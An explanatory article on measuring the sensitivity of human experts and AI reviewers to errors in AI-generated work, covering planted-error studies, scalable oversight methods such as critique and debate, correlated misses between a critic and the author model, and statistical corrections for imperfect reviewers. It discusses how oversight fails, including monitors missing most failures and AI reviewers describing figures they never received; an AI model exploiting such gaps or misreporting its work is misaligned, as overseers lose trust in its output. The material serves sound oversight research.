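The teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues measured whether experts agreed with each AI rating and whether it changed their own. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each rating, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that they had planted errors.

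Dong and colleagues counted a planted error as caught if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught excessive praise more often than excessive criticism (51% versus 40%).

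Counting a neutral 3 as a catch would have raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The researchers also compared the experts' agreement with wrong and correct scores across the whole scale, so that the result wouldn't depend on one cut-off. A planted error received lower agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that experts don't accept AI output blindly, but the experts still missed more than half of the planted errors.

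At these rates, an expert reviewing the original incident table would flag 44 of its 100 errors and 190 of its 1,900 correct rows. Fewer than one in five flags would mark a real error, so the team would need someone to check the flags before changing anything.

The experts seldom revised their own ratings, doing so in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Only about a sixth of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score, so the false scores misled few people who had already recorded a judgement. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own, but an expert who disagrees with a wrong score has no reason to change their rating. For somebody signing off the AI's ratings, the relevant figure is the 44%, because the signer approves the AI's rating and not their own.

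### Flawed papers sent to real reviewers

In the experiments with patient messages, emissions figures and videos, everyone knew they were in a study. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who compared audits with and without logs and code, has also tested reviewers during normal reviewing at a major machine-learning conference. His slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe the design. The researchers wrote a paper and made three flawed versions, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. All the errors were in the main text, so reviewers could not miss them by skipping an appendix. The conference organisers cooperated, and the experiment had ethics approval.

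The flawed papers received 79 reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, reports that only one identified the inserted flaw. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) reports from a talk by Shah that 54 reviewers did not comment on the faulty part, 19 considered it sound and one thought it looked "really fishy". These figures add up to 74, not 79. Makkuni also attributes them to the paper with the most blatant error, while the slides give 79 as the number of reviews in the whole experiment.

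The 19 reviewers who considered the faulty part sound are especially relevant to sign-off because they vouched for something that was wrong, whereas a reviewer who says nothing about a section may not have examined it. *FLAWS* (2025), a paper on finding errors in scientific work, notes that expert reviewers in controlled studies sometimes recommended accepting flawed papers.

One catch in 79 is a sensitivity of about 1%, but that figure is weak evidence about experts in general because it comes from three errors in versions of a single paper. Shah lists generalisability as an important limitation. Conference reviewers also have to judge a paper's originality and importance, often under severe time pressure, so a specialist told to check one proof would probably do better.

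#### Earlier tests at medical journals

Medical journals had tried the same method long before. In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number found. This is some evidence that a signature alone does not make an expert more careful.

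Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

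These averages may understate what the reviewers could have found, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws already has reason to reject a paper and may stop looking. An expert checking the incident table can't stop early, since one wrong row has no bearing on the next. But reviewers also missed errors that should have been decisive. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

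The BMJ trial also tested training. According to ASAPbio, which works on reforming peer review, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concludes in a review that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. A team that trains its expert and measures sensitivity the following week should therefore repeat the test later and record the date with each result.

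### One reviewer, several sensitivities

If experts find some kinds of error more easily than others, a single figure for sensitivity depends on which errors the test included. Based on the catch rates from the emissions experiment, the same reviewer's measured sensitivity could differ substantially between two tables with 100 errors each, if one contained mostly misspelt values and the other mostly errors that involve the rules.

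| Kind of error | Share caught | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt value | 82% | 49 of 60 caught | 8 of 10 caught |
| Value from the wrong cell | 77% | 23 of 30 caught | 15 of 20 caught |
| Value that breaks the rules | 31% | 3 of 10 caught | 22 of 70 caught |
| All errors | | 75 of 100 caught | 45 of 100 caught |

The reviewer is equally skilled both times, but overall sensitivity falls from 75% to 45%. This could happen when a team switches to a better model. If the new model stops making spelling mistakes but still misunderstands the rules, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers find hardest. The 75% sensitivity measured on last year's output would then be far too high.

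A team should therefore report the reviewer's sensitivity separately for each kind of error. It needs these figures, along with the mix of errors in the artifact, to estimate how many errors remain after review.

Measuring an expert's sensitivity to each kind of error takes more planted errors than measuring their average sensitivity. Twenty errors split evenly among four kinds give only five of each, and an expert who catches all five of one kind could still have a true sensitivity to that kind as low as 57%. If the team can't plant enough of every kind, it should focus on the kinds that would do the most damage.

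The kinds of errors reviewers catch may also vary by task. Biro's physicians had about equal difficulty with all four faulty drafts, including the one that only misspelt the name of a medicine, while the emissions participants caught most misspelt values. One likely reason is that the emissions participants checked one specific number on each screen, whereas the physicians had to assess a whole message. An expert may likewise catch more errors if the review form has a separate question for each field than if it has a single approval for the whole row.

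### When planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones because someone has to know about a mistake before copying it. A team that bases its planted errors on ones an expert found in earlier output leaves out every kind that experts never find. In the video experiment, for example, a video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, an error nobody had planted. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues' rules would have excluded a similar planted error because recognising it required outside knowledge.

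Planted errors can also be harder to catch than the model's own. A specialist trying to fool a colleague may write a subtle misreading that the model would never produce, which would make the expert look like a worse reviewer than they are.

A team can check for either problem by comparing how often the first expert catches planted errors and real ones. After the first expert has finished, a second specialist examines a random 300 of the ordinary rows without seeing the first expert's changes. If the second specialist finds 15 real errors in the model's original entries, and the first expert caught only 5 of those but 14 of 20 planted errors, the planted ones were probably too easy. This comparison can't reveal errors that both experts miss, but it is better than assuming that planted and real errors are alike.

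#### Reviewers who expect a test

An expert who knows that the table contains planted errors may look harder than usual, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. In the 1998 journal experiment, one group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. This evidence is indirect, because knowing about a study is different from knowing that someone has planted errors, and reviewers who report on a whole paper may react differently from those checking rows.

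Planting a few errors in every table reduces the problem, because the expert can know that planted errors exist without knowing where or how many, and no table is a special test to prepare for. If this makes the expert more careful, the extra care also helps with finding real errors. The team should vary the planted errors, however, because an expert who learns that they are usually swapped digits may look for those and neglect everything else.

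#### Errors that leave nothing to see

Omissions are hard to plant because the expert has no entry to judge. To measure how well the expert catches them, the team has to delete some rows, give the expert the original collection along with the table, and record which missing reports the expert finds.

Leaving omissions out of the test would inflate the results. In Biro's experiment, the draft for the child with ketoacidosis failed to mention the danger, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged it. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In Litvak's (2026) test, reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, all seven planted errors that every system missed were deletions of information.

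Material that the model actually missed can replace some of the planted omissions. In the British breast-screening experiment, the researchers used cancers that a commercial system had failed to mark. A team could do the same with reports that an earlier version of its model skipped.

#### From lay participants to experts

The emissions experiment used lay participants, and experts would probably do better on some of its errors. For example, someone who works with emissions data would know the two methods behind the BlackBerry figure. Experience also helped the radiologists in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues.

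But experts don't necessarily know a project's own rules. A specialist in industrial accidents may have used another definition of "cause" for 20 years and read the pump room report that way. Experts can also miss simple errors, as most of the physicians did with a misspelt medicine. The lay figures are useful for deciding which kinds of error to plant, but a team should measure sensitivity with the experts who will sign the table, using the same instructions, files and pace as in the real review.

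## Adding AI reviewers

If a team finds that its expert's sensitivity is too low, it can have AI models look for errors as well. This is a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well, or fast enough, on their own. The expert still makes the decision, but has a model's criticism or argument to consider along with the artifact.

### Three methods on one row

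In the row for the pump room flood, "operator error" should be "software fault". The project counts the earliest event as the cause, and a software update had restarted the controller before the operator did anything.

With critique, a model looks for faults and the expert judges what it finds. The critic receives the row, the incident report and the project's definitions. It writes that the cause should be "software fault", quotes the sentence about the update and cites the rule about the earliest event. The expert opens the report at that sentence, confirms the order of events and corrects the row. The method relies on good criticisms being easier to recognise than to think of, and it gives the expert nothing to judge when the critic finds no faults.

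Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. One model defends "operator error" by arguing that the room would have stayed dry if the operator had left the pump alone. The other defends "software fault" by arguing that the operator acted because no alarm sounded. The first model objects that nothing connects the silent alarm to the update, and the second quotes a log entry showing that the restart switched the alarm off. The expert then only has to decide whether the log entry shows this. A single adviser might never have mentioned the log, but an opponent will look for whatever the other side left out. The method fails if the model defending the wrong answer argues better, or if both models misread the report in the same way.

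Decomposition splits the judgement into smaller questions:

- Which events does the report describe, and in what order?
- Which of them contributed to the flood?
- Which contributing event came first?
- Which cause on the project's list fits that event?

Most of these take seconds, but deciding what contributed to the flood still requires knowledge of pumps and alarms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out more generally that some pieces may remain hard enough for experts to disagree about. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

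*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the methods by having models that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

#### Does debate help the judge?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without relevant expertise to choose between a true and a false statement about a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about it. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

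Debate did better than a lone adviser, but the judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. When AI models acted as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped consistently only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debate may therefore be more useful to an expert who has no time to open every incident report than to one who has already read them, provided a program checks that the debaters' quotations are genuine.

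Stronger models may also be harder to oversee by any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often against stronger systems.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Litvak tested how well AI reviewers notice errors by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to eleven AI reviewers. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the eleven caught 93, missing only the seven omissions mentioned earlier.

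In one of those seven cases, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, a reader should ask whether the authors reported their results selectively, but none of the systems did. Someone reviewing the incident table can find the simplest omissions without a language model, by using a short program to compare the list of report numbers with the rows.

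GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors, or about seven comments for each error caught. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not check them. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors, and used a language model to decide which comments matched them. The review cost about 30 cents a paper, so paying an expert to read the comments would cost far more than generating them.

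#### Errors by type, and false flags

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a small change to a quoted value, to blatant, such as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper. They tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which runs calculations in code and retrieves cited papers. The table shows the share of errors caught by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

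| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citation | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Inconsistent number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General, such as a contradiction between sections | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

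The figure for citations in astrophysics is low because a misquoted source, unlike a contradiction between two sections, usually can't be detected from the paper alone. The models seem to have learned enough of the machine-learning literature to catch many misquotations from memory, but in astrophysics they needed to open the source.

Giving a model access to sources was not enough to make it use them. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, never retrieved a cited paper in the astrophysics tests. Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers as a fixed step, caught 20 percentage points more of the citation errors. A critic for the incident table should have to quote the relevant report for every row, including those it passes.

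To measure false flags, the researchers also gave the systems copies of the papers without planted errors, and a panel of AI judges and programs assessed the flags. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each general-purpose system's flags were clearly false. In machine learning, the figure was between 11% and 23% for single models with detailed instructions. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of flags, not of correct items, so they can't be used as the false-alarm rate of a reviewer checking a table. A person checked the judges' verdicts on planted errors for only one paper and did not check their verdicts on false flags.

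### Good criticisms and missed errors

Planted errors show what a reviewer misses but not whether its other comments are worth reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI models, which could open the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence.

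| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human referee for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. The five-criticism limit per paper for AI reviewers may have helped, since the referees could list as many minor points as they liked. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance 60% of the time.

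The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they did not know what was normal in a field. One criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps internal. Another claimed that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias, although the paper corrected for it in a numbered equation. But the AI reviewers also read submitted code, which one scientist admitted they rarely had time to do. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no referee had made, and 82% of those were correct.

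In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Two models reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors and caught 12.1% of them. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave clearly rejected papers average scores of at least 7 out of 10, where human reviewers had given 3.4. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received.

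These studies measured different things. A reviewer that makes five excellent criticisms of a paper with 50 faults has still found only 10% of the faults. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study had a similar weakness. In a follow-up benchmark, the best of twelve models raised only 39% of the human criticisms that scientists had judged correct, significant and well supported.

The models and their instructions also differed. Alharbi used two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, but Zubeldia and colleagues got an equally poor result from a much newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini caught 11.9% of the errors in astrophysics and GPT-5.5 caught 60.5%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%. A team therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer has any particular sensitivity, and should test its own with planted errors, using the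 exact model and instructions it will use in the review.

Favourable opinions of AI reviews can't replace that test. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people involved in a large AI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. Yet 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

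### An expert with an AI critic

An expert and an AI critic can each review well alone but do no better together. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to criticise other models' output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 software developers short programs with planted faults. When the developers started from a ChatGPT review, they kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. In another condition, the researchers supplied a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault. Even then, the developers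 saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

#### Letting people decide the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues had more success by dividing the work between an AI model and people. They built a model that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. They accepted the confident verdicts and gave the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people recruited online.

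| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the sentences it was uncertain about, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone.

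When people saw only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on the others. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong, an example of automation bias. Showing them two opposing arguments, as in a debate, did not help. The benefit of the quotations disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice and did better on their own.

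Even with the best arrangement, most of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody had reviewed. The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the uncertain cases. The other 125 were confident mistakes, and they made up three quarters of the roughly 167 errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy.

#### Helping people agree with the model

A larger set of experiments, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an answer was true or an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and the model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Because the groups and the model often made mistakes on different items, someone who always knew which to believe would have been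 right 78.0% of the time.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, a form of decomposition, a model split the task and people answered the parts where it was uncertain. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the items the model had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the possible answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with decomposition.

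The decomposition left people little to decide. On one dataset, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Some of the fall in accuracy may also come from differences between the groups, since the comparison was observational. Choosing automatically between the human and AI answers did no better, on average, than using the more accurate source throughout.

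The people in both projects were crowdworkers, and specialists may be harder to sway. Two studies suggest where specialists can contribute. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with AI help. They usually did no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings, but they often counted awakenings more accurately when they scored the recordings themselves first and then used the AI as a quality check. A team that needs only the number of incidents per cause might see a similar benefit.

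*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who caught each known error in three experiments run by a scientist and several AI agents. In 8% to 18% of all corrections, the scientist caught another participant's error. In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and two agents then found and fixed the bias causing this. An expert reviewing the incident table might similarly notice that "operator error" is implausibly common at one agency and have the critic look for the reason.

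### Checking only what the critic flags

Suppose a critic reads the incident table before the expert does. It catches 70 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 95 (5%) of the 1,900 correct rows. The expert opens the reports for all 165 flagged rows, recognises 63 of the 70 real errors and dismisses every false flag. That leaves 37 wrong rows, compared with 65 after the expert's unaided review. At 48 seconds a row, the expert's review takes about 2 hours instead of 27.

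This is a large improvement, but the expert has now reviewed only 165 rows, and the 30 errors the critic missed will remain however carefully the expert works. The note "expert reviewed" would be misleading without a statement that the expert reviewed only those rows.

The team can use some of the time it saved to check the critic. The expert could examine a random sample of 300 of the 1,835 rows that the critic passed. The sample would contain about five errors and take another four hours to examine. If the team mixes these rows with the flagged ones and hides the flags, the expert can't tell which rows the critic passed. The team can show the critic's comments after the expert has recorded a judgement.

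### When reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are independent (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they miss exactly the same errors, they will still miss 30%, and the second reviewer will catch no additional errors.

For most pairs of reviewers, the errors they miss are neither independent nor identical. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). The first term is the share that independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With *m* = 0.3, the share is 0.09 + 0.21*r*. The table applies correlations from two of the studies to a pair of reviewers with this miss rate.

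| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 9 |
| Skepthical and Claude Code, on planted errors | 0.27 | 15 |
| People and an AI model, in Shi and colleagues' tasks | 0.41 | 18 |
| Two AI models, in Shi and colleagues' tasks | 0.60 | 22 |
| Reviewers who miss the same errors | 1 | 30 |

A person adds more to an AI reviewer than a second AI model of equal skill does, at least in Shi and colleagues' tasks. But people and models make many of the same mistakes, probably because some items are hard for both.

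Litvak's results show that the benefit of adding AI reviewers runs out quickly. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about 0.015%, so together they should have caught all 100. Instead, they all missed the same seven. Different models did find different errors, but running the same model three times found no more than running it once.

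AI reviewers also tend to make the same points. In the *Nature* study, pairs of criticisms from different AI models matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from different referees. Part of this gap may be because each model could make only five criticisms and chose the most obvious ones. Still, three AI reviewers who agree that a row is correct provide much less evidence than three independent reviewers who agree.

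#### When the critic resembles the author

The most important overlap is between the critic and the model that made the artifact. A model that defines "cause" as the last human action will enter "operator error" for the pump room. A critic built on the same model may use the same definition and approve the row. Planted errors can hide this problem because they come from outside the model, so the critic might catch all of them and still accept its own model's mistakes.

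Evidence on whether AI reviewers miss their own errors is thin. In *FLAWS*, models planted 713 errors that undermined the main claims of machine-learning papers, and five models then tried to find them. GPT 5 found the most, listing 39.1% of the errors among its ten best guesses, although it had planted 265 of them itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had planted the other 448, found the fewest, 19.8%. Gemini might be worse at finding its own errors, or it might just be a weaker reviewer. Planting an error on instruction also differs from making one without noticing.

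Until there is better evidence, a team should choose a critic from a different developer and give it the source reports without the first model's explanations. It should also test the critic on real errors that experts found in the first model's earlier output, recording whether the expert, the critic or both missed each one. If each misses 15 of 50 errors and their misses are independent, they would both miss about 4 or 5 of the same errors. If they both miss 12, the critic adds little, and the team might do better with a second specialist.

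For this comparison to be meaningful, the expert must also work without the critic's model, which is hard to guarantee. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers after a 2026 machine-learning conference, and 22.5% of those forbidden any use of language models reported having used one. An expert who privately asks a chatbot about difficult rows may be consulting the model that filled them in.

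## Calculating and wording what a finished review supports

At the end of a review, the team knows how many rows of the incident table the expert checked, how many the expert flagged, and how many planted errors the expert caught. The team can use these counts to estimate how many rows are still wrong and to write a statement that users can rely on.

### A clean sample from an imperfect reviewer

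By the rule of three, a clean sample of 300 rows puts the error rate below 1%, provided the expert notices every error. An expert with a sensitivity of *s* finds an error in a sampled row only if the row is wrong and the expert notices. If a share *p* of the rows is wrong, the chance of this is *p* × *s*. The clean sample therefore limits *p* × *s*, and not *p* itself, to 1%:

- *p* × *s* is at most 3/*n*
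- *p* is at most 3/(*n* × *s*)

The team divides the usual limit by the expert's sensitivity. At 35% sensitivity, a 1% limit becomes 2.9%, or up to 57 of the 2,000 rows.

| Sensitivity | Limit on the error rate | Wrong rows out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 29 |
| 35% | 2.9% | 57 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 200 |

Sensitivity is an estimate. An expert who caught 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) might catch only 48% of errors overall, which would raise the limit from 1.4% to 2.1%, or 42 rows. A cautious team calculates the limit from the low end of the sensitivity range.

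A clean result sets no limit on the true failure rate unless sensitivity has been measured. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge monitored software agents carrying out transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and it reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. The paper concludes that the 0% can't be used to limit the true rate without independent data from people.

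The paper also warns against mixing units. It measured the judge's sensitivity on patterns of failure, but the reported rate counted single turns in a conversation, so its corrected figures are only rough illustrations. The team would have the same problem if it measured how often the expert notices that a row contains an error, then used that to correct an error rate for single values. An expert could notice a bad row and still miss two of its three wrong values.

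### Correcting the share of rows flagged

If the expert flags some of the sampled rows, the flags will include false alarms as well as real errors. With a false-alarm rate of *a*, the share of rows flagged, *f*, is:

*f* = *s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the wrong rows that the expert catches, and the second is the correct rows that the expert flags by mistake. Solving for the true error rate gives:

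*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result.

Suppose the expert checks 1,000 random rows and flags 80 of them, or 8%. In earlier tests, the expert flagged 53% of wrong rows (the sensitivity) and 3% of correct rows (the false-alarm rate). The estimated error rate is therefore (8 − 3)/(53 − 3), or 10%. At that rate, 100 wrong rows would produce 53 flags and 900 correct rows would produce 27, which adds up to the 80 observed. The 920 rows that the expert passed would include 47 wrong ones, so a passed row has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

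The result is sensitive to both of the measured rates:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3% | 10.0% |
| 53% | 1% | 13.5% |
| 53% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 35% | 3% | 15.6% |
| 70% | 3% | 7.5% |

If the false-alarm rate were 9%, the formula would give a negative error rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such an impossible value can arise when the rates come from material unlike the material under review. The formula can't give an error rate at all when sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, because the expert then flags the same share of rows however many are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is already unstable when the two rates are close. It adds that a team can reuse one set of measured rates for the output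 of several models only if the reviewer performs equally well on all of them.

#### When errors are rare

A small mistake in the false-alarm rate matters most when there are few real errors to find. Edwards and colleagues describe an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 people without HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

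In the incident example, suppose the expert's rates came from catching 53 of 100 planted errors and flagging 9 of 300 rows that a specialist had confirmed as correct. Using the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 5% to 15%. Treating the two rates as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 7% to 13%. Adding confirmed correct rows would narrow the interval more than adding planted errors here, because the false-alarm rate contributes about three times as much to the variance as the sensitivity does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide test items between the two types that makes the interval as short as possible.

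*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the standard interval, which relies on a normal approximation, performs poorly. Simulation is an alternative. In their study of AI reviewers for *Nature* journals, Kim and colleagues used a model to judge whether pairs of criticisms made the same point, then corrected the results for its mistakes. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the papers and the model's measured rates, and took the middle 95% of the answers as the interval. They acknowledge that this still assumes the same rates for all 65,704 pairs.

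#### A careful check of a smaller sample

A team can also estimate the error rate without measuring the expert's sensitivity. A second specialist carefully checks a random 300 of the 1,000 rows the expert reviewed and finds 30 wrong, or 10%. The expert had flagged 9% of those 300 rows but 8% of all 1,000. The 300 therefore probably contain slightly more errors than the rest, so the team lowers its estimate by a fraction of that one-point difference. If that fraction, called the weight, is 0.6, the estimate becomes 9.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes this method, called PPI++, which chooses the weight that gives the most precise estimate. The estimate depends on the second specialist being right, since it leaves out any error that both people miss.

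### What remains after a full review

Suppose the expert reads all 2,000 rows, which include 50 planted errors, and finds 35 of the planted errors and 42 real ones. The expert's sensitivity is 35/50, or 70%. If the 42 are also 70% of the real errors, there were 60 real errors (42/0.7), and the expert missed 18. Programmers used the same idea in the 1970s, putting known bugs into code to estimate how many others their testers had missed.

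The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, that all 42 finds are real, and that the expert corrected each of them properly. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails or the measured sensitivity is off by chance.

| What differs | Errors before review | Errors still in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 18 |
| Sensitivity is really 56%, the low end of the range for 35 of 50 | 75 | 33 |
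| Sensitivity is really 81%, the high end | 52 | 10 |
| The expert catches real errors half as often as planted ones | 120 | 78 |
| Six of the 42 rows were correct, and the expert made them wrong | 51 | 21 |
| Four of the 42 corrections put in another wrong cause | 60 | 22 |

The most damaging failure occurs when planted errors differ from real ones, and planting more errors would not fix it.

If the expert finds no real errors, the same formula gives zero errors remaining, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to estimate how many errors the expert could plausibly have missed. At 35% sensitivity, the chance of missing all of *k* errors is 0.65 to the power *k*. That is 7.5% for six errors and 4.9% for seven, so the table probably contains no more than six. The limit after a clean sample of 300 rows was higher, at 57, because the expert had not seen the other 1,700.

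### Two experts and the errors they share

A team that hasn't planted errors can have two experts review the whole table separately and compare what they find. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the first expert finds 50 errors and the second finds 40, of which 25 were also found by the first. The second expert therefore found half of the first expert's errors. If the second expert also found half of all the errors, the total is 80. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two experts' counts divided by the number of errors both found, which here is 50 × 40/25 = 80. Together, the experts found 65 different errors, so an estimated 15 remain.

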